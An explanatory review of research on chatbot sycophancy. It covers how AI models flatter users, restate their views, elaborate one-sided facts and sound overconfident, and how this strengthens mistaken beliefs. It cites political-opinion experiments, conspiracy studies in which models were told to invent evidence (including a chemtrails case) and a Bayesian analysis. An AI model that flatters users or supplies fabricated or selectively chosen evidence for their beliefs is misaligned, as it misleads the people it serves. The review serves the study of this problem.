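# When language models make a user's mistaken belief more persuasive than the user could

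## How strengthening a belief differs from agreeing with it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often fit their answers to what the user believes or wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Most early studies measured how often it occurs. More recent studies examine whether people who bring a mistaken idea to a chatbot come away believing it more firmly, because the chatbot supplied wording, reasons and confidence that they did not have.

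In an invented example, a user tells a chatbot, "I think skipping breakfast is what gives me headaches." The idea is doubtful, though not absurd. Headaches have many causes, and the user mentions no record of when they skipped breakfast and when they had headaches. Five possible replies follow, each made up of a single element.

| Term | Meaning | Reply to the headache sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The model says that the user is right, and adds nothing else | "Yes, you're right." |
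| Validation | Praise, warmth or approval directed at the user or the user's thinking | "You're very good at noticing what your body is telling you." |
| Restatement | The user's own claim put into the model's words, with no new reasons | "So it's the missed morning meal that brings the headaches on." |
| Elaboration | Reasons, facts, examples or implications that the model adds to the user's claim | "Blood sugar can drop after a night without food, and that can bring on a headache. It would also explain why yours start before lunch." |
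| Confident framing | Wording that expresses more certainty than the evidence supports | "Skipping breakfast is definitely the cause of your headaches." |

Agreement gives the user a second opinion, but its value as evidence depends on whether the model would have disagreed with a wrong idea. If the model agrees with everyone, its agreement tells the user nothing. Validation, such as telling users that they read their bodies well, is not evidence about what causes their headaches, though it may lead them to trust their hunches more, including this one. Restating the belief makes it clearer and easier to remember and repeat, but gives the user no new reason to believe it.

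Elaboration gives the user much more than agreement does. They now have a mechanism, falling blood sugar, and a pattern that seems to fit it, so they could answer a friend who asked why they think so. Both the mechanism and the pattern can mislead. Falling blood sugar may cause headaches in general but play no part in this user's. The user never said that the headaches start before lunch, but may well accept that detail if they half remember a few late-morning ones. The elaboration also leaves out rival explanations, such as poor sleep. Confident framing only removes the "I think", without adding any reason for the belief.

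Real replies mix these elements, and some are hard to separate. The restatement above, for example, drops the user's "I think", which moves it some way towards confident framing. Still, researchers have good grounds for distinguishing at least agreement from praise. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) does so formally. If *c* is the user's claim, *y* the model's answer and *y\** the correct answer, then sycophantic agreement is *y* = *c* ≠ *y\** and genuine agreement is *y* = *c* = *y\**. Exaggerated praise of the user counts separately, whether or not the claim is true. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) makes the same distinction in words. Agreement concerns whether a model adopts the user's position, praise concerns how highly it rates the position or the person, and a reply can contain either without the other.

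Ordinary readers make a similar distinction. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings fell into three related clusters, which the researchers named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. The finished scale has a serious gap for studying what strengthens a belief, because none of its eight items covers new reasons or facts. A bare "yes" and a page of supporting argument could therefore earn the same score.

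*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which the model validates a claim, preference or self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Agreement and warmth are not sycophantic by themselves. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) requires three things: the user gives a cue about what they believe or want, the model shifts towards it, and the shift compromises independent judgement. A bare "yes" to the headache sentence probably counts as sycophancy under both accounts, since the claim needed a qualification and got none.

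Sycophancy is a property of the model's answer, whereas a stronger belief is a change in the user, so either can occur without the other. A user may read a sycophantic reply and be no more confident than before. A model can also raise someone's confidence in a true claim without sycophancy, by giving good reasons for it. Even a model that argues for the user's mistake may not be sycophantic, because it may have learned that mistake from its training text and would have given anyone the same answer.

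### Two meanings of "more persuasive"

When people say that a chatbot makes a claim more persuasive, they may mean that the user comes to believe it more strongly, or that the model's version would convince other people better than the user's version. To study the user's own belief, researchers need the user's ratings from before and after the conversation. To study the effect on others, they need readers with no stake in the claim, some of whom see the user's version while others see the model's.

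A reply can persuade other people without making the user more confident, and the reverse can also happen. A user who is already 98 percent sure can hardly become more confident, but the blood-sugar explanation may still persuade the rest of the family. Or a user may gain confidence from a reply that strangers find weak, because the idea was the user's own or because the reply was flattering. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested replies on outsiders. Crowd-workers who did not hold a given misconception chose between replies that argued convincingly for it and replies that corrected it. Such a test cannot measure how a reply changes the believer's confidence. It also compares the sycophantic reply with a correction rather than with the believer's own wording, so it does not show how much the model's wording added.

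### Measuring a change in belief

Belief strength is how probable or certain a person thinks a claim is, and researchers usually have people rate it from 0 to 100. The simplest way to measure a change is to subtract a rating taken before the person talks to the chatbot from one taken afterward. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) used this scale in a three-round puzzle, where 0 meant that the participant's current answer was certainly incorrect and 100 that it was certainly correct, and subtracted the first rating from the last. Participants could change their answer between rounds, so the difference tracks confidence in whatever they believed at the time, which is not quite the same as confidence in one fixed claim.

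Attitude extremity is how far a person's position lies from the midpoint of a scale, as distinct from how certain they are of it. On a scale from 0 to 100, a position *x* has extremity |*x* − 50|. Someone who moves from 30 to 70 on whether a city should cap rents has changed sides, but their extremity is 20 both before and after. Two people at 80 have the same extremity but can differ in how easily a counterargument would change their minds. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, a handbook chapter on the psychology of likes, dislikes and opinions, treat extremity and certainty as separate dimensions that correlate only modestly and respond to different influences. For a factual claim like the one about breakfast, a rating of "95 percent likely" expresses both. For political and moral opinions, a study needs a separate question for each, and a result on one does not carry over to the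 other.

A rise between two ratings does not yet show that the chatbot caused it. People grow more extreme when they express an attitude repeatedly, and even when they merely have time to think about an issue, as Tormala and Rucker note in their review of older experiments. Anyone who types out a belief and explains it to a chatbot is doing both. Researchers therefore assign some participants at random to a control group and compare the changes:

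effect of the chatbot = (after − before, with the chatbot) − (after − before, in the control group)

Suppose that people who discuss their headache theory with a chatbot go from 60 to 70 on average, and the control group goes from 60 to 66. The chatbot then accounts for 4 of the 10 points.

The measured effect of a conversation with AI depends on what the control group does. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), the control group decides without any chat. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of whether conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, the control group chats with the same model about an unrelated topic (the American medical system, firefighters, or cats versus dogs). An unrelated chat evens out the time spent and the experience of talking to a machine. But people discussing firefighters aren't thinking about their own belief, so the difference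 between the groups can still include part of the effect of simply thinking about it.

Some experiments compare an agreeable chatbot with one that disagrees, but have no group that goes without a chat. For example, people might start with an average belief rating of 60, stay at 60 either without a chat or after talking to the agreeable chatbot, and drop to 45 after talking to the disagreeing one. The 15-point gap between the chatbots would come entirely from the disagreeing one, but without the no-chat group it could be mistaken for evidence that agreement strengthened people's beliefs. Conlon and Schwardmann raise this objection to an earlier experiment, arguing that comparing a sycophantic AI with an anti-sycophantic one does not identify the effect of using AI rather than deciding without it.

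In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested an affirming, a neutral and a challenging chatbot alongside a group with no AI, because affirming and challenging a user might each have an effect. People who talked to the affirming chatbot felt more certain of their perspective than people who talked to the challenging one, but not significantly more than people who talked to the neutral one. Without the neutral chatbot, the difference could have been mistaken for an effect of affirmation alone. Comparing an affirming chatbot with a neutral one isolates what affirmation adds to a conversation. It doesn't measure the effect of the whole conversation, because a neutral chatbot also offers perspectives that may raise or lower a person's confidence.

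The choice of model also affects what a study can show. Researchers can learn what flattery can do by telling a chatbot to flatter its users, but they need to test a default model to learn what people ordinarily encounter. A default model is used as released, with no instruction to agree, disagree or persuade. Length also limits most designs. A delusional spiral is a conversation over which a user's confidence in a false belief keeps rising. If researchers measure confidence only at the start and end, they can't distinguish a steady rise from a single early jump.

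### Why training can produce sycophancy

Sycophancy comes partly from how developers have used human ratings to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict those choices, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score highly with the preference model. If raters lean towards replies that match the user's views, the score rewards agreement, along with whatever reasons and polish came with it. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found signs of this preference. They had a language model label 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, and whether a reply matched the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which one people had preferred. People were also more likely to prefer truthful replies.

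A rater's bias toward sycophantic replies does not necessarily make the trained model more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic replies are over-represented among the highest-scoring replies that the model already tends to produce. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

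Newer evidence suggests that human ratings contribute less to sycophancy than they had seemed to. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Before learning to follow instructions, all three already sided with the user's stated opinion about 72 percent of the time on a two-option test. The next stage trains a model to imitate example replies, and by the end of it the models had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that the model they followed was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

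Raters also vary in how much they favor agreeable replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded replies in three collections of human preferences and measured how much more often the preferred reply was the more agreeable of the pair than the less agreeable. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and ties were the most common outcome in all three. On mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, the margin reached 23.4 points among visitors to a public site for comparing chatbots, and fell to −2.3 among annotators recruited in five countries for a project on diverse values. It evidently depends a good deal on who does the rating and under what instructions. Yang and colleagues tested small models and used fixed sets of preferred and rejected replies for preference training, so their results do not rule out that live feedback from users can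 make a large commercial model more agreeable, as OpenAI believes it did.

### Three views of what happens to the user

On one view, elaboration strengthens a user's belief because the user treats facts and arguments picked to fit the belief as evidence. Batista and Griffiths argue for this with a model of a rational reasoner. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, likewise attribute stronger attitudes to one-sided facts.

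Others hold that people grow surer of themselves when a chatbot takes their side, whether or not it adds an argument. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the main source for this view. It develops the view for quarrels between people, where the belief being strengthened is that one was in the right.

Conlon and Schwardmann argue that ordinary AI advice moderates people's views more than it hardens them. They say a default model may well flatter users and favour their side, but it also raises enough points the users had not considered to pull them back from their initial leaning.

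## The view that added facts and arguments raise belief

If elaboration is what strengthens a belief, a chatbot that supplies facts on the user's side should strengthen it more than one that only expresses approval. To test this, researchers need chatbots that do one without the other. The word "sycophancy" does not distinguish the two behaviors. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions in which AI chatbots play a part, notes that people use the word for validating a belief, elaborating one, effusiveness, and emotional mirroring.

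### Facts and approval in conversations about politics

Rathje and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Participants rated their position, and how certain they were of it, before and after a short conversation with a chatbot. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. The first experiment had 1,083 Americans in four groups. One group discussed gun control with the default GPT-4o. A second talked to a GPT-4o that the researchers had told to affirm the participant's perspective, and a third to one told to question it. The control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment repeated this design with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the other three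 topics.

The sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeing chatbot made them less so. According to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, extremity rose by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04 after the sycophantic conversation, while the disagreeing chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These shifts are small. If extremity is measured as distance from the midpoint of a 100-point scale, an increase of 2.68 points would move a supporter of gun control from 80 to just under 83. The default GPT-4o did not significantly raise extremity, although the researchers had predicted that it would.

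The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested facts and approval separately. It dropped the default model and used two versions each of the sycophantic and disagreeing chatbots. One sycophantic chatbot gave participants facts that supported their side, while the other validated them and gave no facts. The disagreeing chatbots also had one version with facts and one without. The researchers used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to check that the results did not depend on one company's model.

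When the chatbots gave facts, people who had talked to the sycophantic one had more extreme attitudes afterward than people who had talked to the disagreeing one. Iyer reports that when the chatbots gave no facts, the two groups did not differ in extremity. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drove the effects on extremity and certainty, whereas validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation. If they are right, a developer could remove all of a chatbot's flattery and make it less pleasant to use, but its one-sided facts could still harden opinions.

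That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence behind it, which compares sycophantic chatbots with disagreeing ones. Facts against a position may moderate people more than facts in favour harden them. Suppose that, relative to the control group, extremity rose by 1 point with a sycophantic chatbot, whether it gave supporting facts or only validation. Suppose also that extremity stayed level when a chatbot disagreed without facts and fell by 4 points when it disagreed with facts. The gap between sycophantic and disagreeing chatbots would then be 5 points with facts and only 1 without, yet adding facts to validation would not have made the believer more extreme. A direct test of the added facts compares the two sycophantic chatbots with each other. The first experiment makes the invented numbers less likely, since its sycophantic chatbot did push people above the control group, but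 that chatbot was free to use both facts and praise.

The lack of a difference between the chatbots without facts is also weaker evidence than it may look, because an experiment of this size can easily miss a small effect of approval. If the researchers divided participants evenly, each of the five groups had fewer than 240 people, and the effects are only a few points. A clear difference in one pair of groups and an unclear one in another does not by itself show that the difference is larger in the first pair.

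Studies of political views may also understate the effect of approval. Most people who hold a view on abortion already know many others who share it, so further agreement adds little. But someone who has just quarrelled with a friend may have told nobody else about it, and in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were surer that they had been in the right after talking to approving chatbots.

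Rathje and colleagues also found that sycophantic chatbots inflated people's belief that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People who think more highly of their own intelligence might come to trust their own views more, so approval could also strengthen their beliefs, but more slowly. The conversations were too brief to test this.

### Arguing for a theory that people half believe

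In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied factual claims, which can be true or false in a way that a position on gun control cannot. Across four studies, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. An automated fact-check of the theories from the first three studies classed 91 percent as false and 2 percent as true.

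Participants rated their theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and only those who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. The participant's own description of the theory was the first message, so the chatbot replied to the theory as that person understood it. People could send up to ten messages and sent four or five on average. In three of the four studies, the researchers told the model to make the most compelling case it could, to argue as a confident expert, and to invent evidence if that helped.

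The first study used a version of GPT-4o that lacked its usual safeguards. Average belief started at 55, then rose by 13.6 points among people whose chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points among the rest. The two shifts did not differ significantly in size. The second study used GPT-4o with its ordinary safeguards, but the model still argued for the theory in 97 percent of the conversations where the researchers had asked it to. The third study added an instruction to use only true claims, and the fourth used newer models from four companies.

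| Model | Belief when it argued for the theory | Belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o with its usual safeguards | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only true claims | +4.55 | −10.98 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

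The first two columns of figures are in points on the belief scale. A claim counts as false if an AI fact-checker with web access scored its accuracy below 40 out of 100.

The models added a great deal to what participants supplied. Participants wrote about 120 words each, while GPT-4o wrote about 820 words per conversation in the first study and 1,250 in the second, and the newer models averaged 2,580. In the three GPT-4o studies, a conversation contained 35 claims on average, of which 12 or 13 were concrete, checkable and relevant to the theory. Many of the others were context or commentary.

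One conversation from the second study shows how this could happen. A participant suspected that the government was spreading chemtrails, the supposed chemical trails behind aircraft, to control people's behaviour, and rated the idea at 49. GPT-4o endorsed it and supplied fabricated evidence. The participant began with tentative remarks about what the trails might affect, later wrote that people needed to stand up to those in power, and afterwards rated the idea at 99. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, and it is far from typical. The average rise in that study was 11.9 points, and in the first study only 7 percent of those who heard the case for their theory moved 40 points or more towards it.

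Participants' ratings are consistent with the idea that new material persuaded them. In the first study, participants whose chatbot promoted the theory rated it 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they had not heard before, compared with 5.14 among those whose chatbot argued against the theory. They also rated its arguments as stronger, and found it more collaborative and about equally unbiased. The second study found the same pattern. But Costello and colleagues also report a combined score across all four studies, limited to conversations in which the model argued as instructed, and that score favours the chatbots that argued against the theories. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier ratings, so it is safer to limit the finding about novelty to the first two studies.

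David Rand, a co-author, told The Wall Street Journal in an interview carried by To Vima that conspiracy theories are particularly vulnerable to evidence, because most are so implausible that the truth makes more sense once someone hears it. That would give truth an advantage, but the averages for GPT-4o without a truth instruction show none. Rand's explanation may still hold for a minority of people. In the first study, 16 percent of those who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points away from it, more than twice the share who moved that far the other way. Arguing for a theory often persuaded people that there might be something in it, while arguing against one more often led them to drop it.

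### When the model may use only true claims

The third study comes closest to changing the evidence while keeping the chatbot on the same side. The researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for the theories, the share of its claims that were false fell to 5.9 percent, and the average gain in belief fell to 4.55 points, a little over a third of the earlier gain. Its arguments against the theories stayed about as effective as before.

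Part of that drop came from the model changing sides. In 14.8 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not try to. It often began to lay out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the other 85.2 percent it did argue for the theory, and there the gain was 64 percent of the gain in the second study, or roughly 7.6 points. Together these figures come close to the reported average:

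0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3

By this rough arithmetic, the gain fell from 11.9 to about 7.6 because true arguments for the theories persuaded people less, then to about 4.5 because the model sometimes argued against the theories. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the model changing sides, but their figures suggest that the less persuasive arguments mattered at least as much.

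The fall to 7.6 supports the elaboration view because the chatbot was still arguing for the theory, as it had in the second study. If taking that side were all that mattered, limiting the model to true claims should have made no difference. Two other things may explain some of the drop. A model that has to be accurate may also express itself more cautiously, so people may have responded to less confident framing as well as to weaker evidence. The model may also have been more likely to argue for theories with more truth in them, so the theories it promoted in the third study may not match those in the second. If so, limiting the model to true claims could reduce its persuasiveness by more than the figures suggest, because the least defensible theories would have dropped out of the comparison.

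The remaining 7.6 points are perhaps more troubling, since the model produced them mostly with true statements. In the quarter of conversations where the model's claims were most accurate, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first study, 11.5 in the second and 5.12 in the third. A chatbot can pick out suggestive facts, leave out the context, or place two true statements side by side so that they imply something false. Psychologists call this paltering. The blood-sugar explanation for a user's headaches can mislead in the same way, and checking each claim will not catch the error.

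Among the newer models, there is also little sign that making more false claims makes a model more persuasive. Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims about half as often as Grok 4 or Gemini 3 Pro, yet raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many other ways, including style. Still, a claim's persuasiveness seems to depend on whether it looks like evidence to the user, who can rarely check during a conversation whether it is.

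### Correction, refusal and what people would post

Because the studies had exposed people to falsehoods, all participants whose chatbot had promoted a theory were corrected before leaving. They read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o that was given the whole earlier conversation and instructed to rebut each false claim. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.81 points below where it had started. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below the start. The chemtrails participant's belief fell from 99 to 10.

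The new belief may have fallen for reasons other than the loss of the claims that supported it. The correction also told people that their source had deceived them, which gave them a reason to distrust everything the source had said, and the second conversation was itself a well-informed case against the theory. The correction came within minutes, and these studies didn't measure how firmly people would have held the belief a month later or how well a correction would have worked by then. Outside an experiment, users are seldom told that their last conversation was misleading.

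Three of the four newer models, Claude, Gemini and Grok, mostly followed the instruction to promote a theory. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6 percent. Only 3.6 percent of its claims were false, and belief fell by 14 points among people who were meant to hear the case in favour. So a capable model can resist an instruction to mislead, even when it has permission to make things up.

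The fourth study also tested whether people would share what they had come to believe. Participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before the conversation and another after it, and rated how likely they would be to share each. Among people who heard the case against the theory, the proportion who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. The case for the theory did much less to increase support. The proportion who would post in support rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, both just short of statistical significance, and did not reliably change with Gemini. With GPT-5.2 it fell by 20.8 points.

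Private belief had moved about as far in one direction as in the other, so something else must explain the difference in posting. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately entertain, since spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. Even among participants whose belief had not moved the way the chatbot argued, those who had heard the case against the theory shifted further in what they would post. A chatbot may therefore leave someone more convinced of a theory without making them promote it publicly. The posts were hypothetical, though, and someone who will not post a claim may still repeat it to a spouse.

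### From instructed models to ordinary conversations

In all four studies, the researchers told the model which side to argue. Even the GPT-4o with its ordinary safeguards was not a default model in the sense used here, because it was instructed to persuade. The experiments show how far evidence supplied by a model can move people, but not how often a model supplies it unasked. There is some reason to think that this happens. Batista and Griffiths, whose formal model explains why selected evidence can mislead even a rational reasoner, remark that a user who asks whether movies are getting longer will probably get an affirming reply, and so will one who asks whether they are getting shorter. But affirming a user's suggestion is not the same as supplying a dozen checkable claims for it. Researchers have to measure directly how far models favour a user's leaning under an ordinary prompt, as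 Conlon and Schwardmann do.

The participants were also undecided by design. Someone who starts at 55 can rise 45 points, whereas a convinced believer at 90 can rise only 10. The undecided may also know less about their theory, which makes a chatbot's facts more likely to be new to them. Costello and colleagues leave the question of entrenching existing believers to future work. The political experiments came closer to testing this, since many participants already had a side, and the sycophantic chatbot increased their extremity by only 2.68 points. The exact ratio between the two figures means little, because they measure different things on different topics and Costello's models were allowed to fabricate. Still, the smaller shift in the political experiments is what one would expect if added facts have the most effect on people who know few already, or if settled opinions are harder to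 change.

No group in the conspiracy studies talked to a chatbot that endorsed the theory without giving reasons. The promoting chatbot agreed, elaborated, sounded confident and kept going when the conversation drifted, so its 13.6-point effect can't be attributed to any one of these behaviors. The chatbot that argued against the theory moved people just as far while siding with their doubts, which is some evidence against attributing the effect to agreement with a belief they already held. But someone whose belief is at 55 has nearly as much doubt as belief, so either chatbot could have felt like an ally.

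The researchers also included no group without a persuasive chat, because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change in people who talked to an AI about something else. Participants were randomly assigned, so the gap between the two chatbots, 25.7 points in the first study, is solid evidence that the model's arguments changed people's beliefs. It is less certain how much of the gap was a rise in belief and how much was a fall. For instance, if spending several minutes thinking about a conspiracy theory raised belief by 3 points on its own, the promoting chatbot would account for a rise of 10.6 points and the other chatbot for a fall of 15.1.

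Costello and colleagues pooled their studies and estimated that the gap between the two chatbots' effects was 17.5 points among the quarter of people who were hardest to persuade and 39.1 among the quarter who were easiest. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Political identification and religiosity were not reliably linked to how much people's beliefs changed. If the same holds outside the laboratory, the average from a paid sample may overstate the effect on habitual users and understate it for new users who trust AI.

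Of these studies, only the first two political experiments included an uninstructed model. In the one on gun control, GPT-4o was free to bring in any facts, and people's attitudes did not become significantly more extreme. The model may not have elaborated, or it may have elaborated on both sides of the question and the effects cancelled out.

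## Why evidence chosen to fit a belief misleads a careful reasoner

Two theoretical papers argue that sound reasoning does not stop true but one-sided facts from strengthening a mistaken belief. Batista and Griffiths support this claim with a proof and an experiment, and Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) support it with simulated conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The hypothetical user in both papers weighs each piece of evidence as probability theory requires and has no wish to be proved right. The user's only error is assuming that the chatbot would have offered the same evidence to someone who believed the opposite.

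### What one reply is worth

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a belief when new evidence arrives. It is simplest with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. Suppose the user who blames skipped breakfasts for headaches keeps a diary, and a headache follows 60 percent of skipped breakfasts if the theory is right and 40 percent if it is wrong. A skipped breakfast followed by a headache then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. A user who is 50 percent sure has odds of 1, so one such day raises the odds to 1.5, a probability of 60 percent. A skipped breakfast without a headache has a ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two thirds, and would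 bring the user back to 50 percent.

The correct ratio also depends on how the evidence reached the user. If a chatbot agrees with everyone, the ratio for its "yes, you're right" is 1, so the odds should not change. The ratio is also close to 1 when a chatbot searches a long diary for a day with a headache and reports it, because it will almost certainly find one whether or not the user's belief is true. The report is true but should barely change the odds, yet a user who thinks the day was picked at random will still multiply them by 1.5.

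### Examples drawn from the user's own hypothesis

The user in Batista and Griffiths's proof has seen initial evidence, *d*₀, and gives each hypothesis *h* a probability, *p*(*h* | *d*₀). The user picks one hypothesis, *h\**, with a chance equal to its probability, and tells the chatbot about it. The chatbot replies with a new piece of data.

An unbiased chatbot ignores *h\** and draws its data from whatever process really operates in the world. After *n* replies the user's belief in each hypothesis is proportional to

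*p*(*h* | *d*₀) × *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) × … × *p*(*d*ₙ | *h*)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Over many replies, the average of log *p*(*d* | *h*) settles at a fixed value for each hypothesis, which is highest for the hypothesis that best predicts what the world produces. This advantage is multiplied by *n*, so as *n* grows it eventually outweighs any starting belief. If the true hypothesis is among those the user considers at all, the user ends up certain of it.

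A sycophantic chatbot draws its data from *p*(*d* | *h\**), the data that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true. The user updates as before, but the same sum now favors the hypothesis that best predicts such data, which is *h\** itself. A user who keeps stating *h\** therefore grows more and more certain of it, however far it is from the truth, even though the only evidence from the world was *d*₀.

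The other half of the proof concerns users as a group, and takes three steps.

1. After seeing *d*₁, a user's belief in *h* is *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) × *p*(*h* | *d*₀) ÷ *p*(*d*₁). Here *p*(*d*₁) is how likely the user thought that data was beforehand, summed over every hypothesis.
2. To get an average, weight each possible *d*₁ by how often the chatbot supplies it. Users pick *h\** in proportion to their beliefs and the chatbot draws from *h\**, so that frequency is the same *p*(*d*₁).
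3. The two cancel, which leaves *p*(*h* | *d*₀) multiplied by the sum of *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) over all possible data. That sum is 1, so the average belief in *h* is *p*(*h* | *d*₀), exactly where it started.

In the diary example, suppose many users are 50 percent sure of the breakfast theory, which is false. Half of them state the theory, and the chatbot gives them evidence that would be typical if it were true. Among these users, 60 percent become 60 percent sure of the theory and the rest drop to 40 percent, for an average of 52. The other half state that breakfast has nothing to do with it, and their average belief in the theory falls to 48 percent. Everyone has received evidence, and each half has on average become more confident in the view it stated, but the average belief in the theory across the whole group is still 50 percent. An unbiased chatbot would have lowered the average in both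 halves to 48 percent.

In a long conversation, each user drifts towards certainty about something, even if they state whatever they currently find likely instead of repeating the same hypothesis every time. Since the group's average belief cannot move, half of the users who began at 50 percent must end up certain of the false theory.

### The number-rule experiment

To test this on people, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason's participants learned that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule, and tried to work out the rule by proposing their own triples. The rule was "increasing numbers". People who suspected "even numbers going up by two" tended to propose triples such as 8-10-12, which fit both rules, and took the result as support. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which sets language models the same puzzle, reports that 6 of Wason's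 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule, and 21 were eventually right. Testing cases that fit one's own guess isn't always a mistake, because such a case can refute the guess if the real rule is narrower.

In the new version the rule was "all three numbers must be even", and the chatbot supplied the triples. The 557 participants saw 2-4-6, stated a rule and rated how likely it was to be correct. They then received a new triple from GPT-5.1 and answered again, for three rounds in all. The researchers assigned each person to one of five versions of the chatbot.

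| Version | How it produced the triples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Took them from a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Chose even numbers that broke the participant's stated rule | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction about triples, but told to validate the participant enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Chose even numbers that fitted the participant's stated rule | 8.4% |
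| Default | No instruction beyond running the game | 5.9% |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who talked to the default model, yet their confidence fell by 56.8 points between the first rating and the last. Confidence also fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming model, but it rose by 5.4 with the default model and 9.5 with the confirming one. Even the confirming model gave only valid examples of the real rule, so participants who became surer of a wrong answer had been told nothing false.

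The evidence on discovery is less complete than the headline ratio suggests. Batista and Griffiths predicted that fewer people would discover the rule with confirming feedback than with disconfirming feedback, but the difference (8.4 versus 14.1 percent) was not statistically significant (*p* = .143). People using the default model did worse than those using the disconfirming one, by a narrow margin on a one-sided test. Only the difference from random sequences was large, at 23.6 percentage points, and it came from an exploratory analysis outside the researchers' main predictions.

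That pattern still makes sense under their theory, which compares a sycophantic source with an unbiased one and doesn't cover a contrary one. For someone who believes "goes up by two", a disconfirming triple might be 2-8-14. That refutes the guess but suggests "goes up by equal steps", which is also wrong. Random even numbers refute many wrong rules at once. A chatbot that always contradicts its users also chooses its evidence by what they believe, and it may make them less confident without making them much better informed.

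The 5.4-point rise in confidence with the default chatbot is relative to the same people's earlier confidence, and no group went through three rounds without new triples. Some of the rise could therefore come from people getting used to the game. Batista and Griffiths also report that the default and confirming chatbots raised confidence by equivalent amounts, but they counted any difference within 11.3 points as equivalent, which is about twice the default chatbot's effect.

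More participants also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1 percent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent in the confirming group. If those who left were the most confused, the results overstate how much random sequences helped. This is unlikely to overturn the main result. Even if a fifth of the random group left without naming a rule and none of them would have found it, the discovery rate would fall from 29.5 to about 24 percent, which is still four times the default model's rate.

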